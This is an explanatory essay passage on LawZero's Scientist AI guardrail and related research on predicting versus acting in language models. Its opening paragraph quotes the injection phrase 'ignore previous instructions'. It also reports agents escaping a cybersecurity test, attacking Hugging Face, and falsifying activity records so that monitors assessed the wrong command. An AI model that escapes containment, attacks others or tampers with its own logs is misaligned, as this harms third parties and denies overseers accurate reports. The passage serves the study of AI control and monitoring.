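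Third parties can also interfere while the system is in use. Contextualisation gives some protection against instructions hidden in a document, since "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. But a guardrail can only judge an agent's actions from the information it receives. Lu and Bengio describe how OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Even a perfectly honest Predictor reading that record would have assessed the wrong command. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside limits on what agents can access and monitoring through a channel that the agents can't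 alter.

### From design to working system

LawZero's *Research* lists papers on the design and one experiment, but no results from a trained Predictor. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a language model's internal processing of one sentence and asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often answered perfectly. The result could matter for safety if models can use similar signals to tell that they are in training, but the experiment didn't test the Predictor.

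In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start the Predictor from an existing language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one on contextualised data could give early evidence of whether the approach makes models safer and more accurate.

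Existing models offer some evidence on whether to separate predicting from acting. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions further trained on human feedback. The further-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token on nine collections of text, including web pages, news and chat data. They remained worse even after Li and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on text from those collections, so the gap wasn't just a change of style.

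Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is planning. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to rely on what it will write later, so it keeps to a few predictable continuations. When the further-trained models continued their own text, they gave the most likely next token a probability of nearly 90% on average, compared with less than 70% for base models. In 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in about 60. A model that predicts other people's text needs to spread probability over the different ways the text could continue. The models tested are old, but the finding fits the more recent result that post-training makes models worse at predicting people's choices. Li and colleagues propose combining a model that acts with a separate one that predicts, much as LawZero does.

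Training a model to predict its environment seems to improve both its predictions and its actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on predicting how a computer environment will respond raised a model's accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3% on records of command-line tasks. The model also became a better agent. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages. Before the training, the model tried changing a setting that couldn't fix the problem. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject the messages before reaching that setting, and fixed the right one instead.

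Predicting a mail server is different from predicting people, so this doesn't refute Li and colleagues. But it suggests that a good predictor would also be a valuable component for anyone building an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and leave the safety of such systems to future work.
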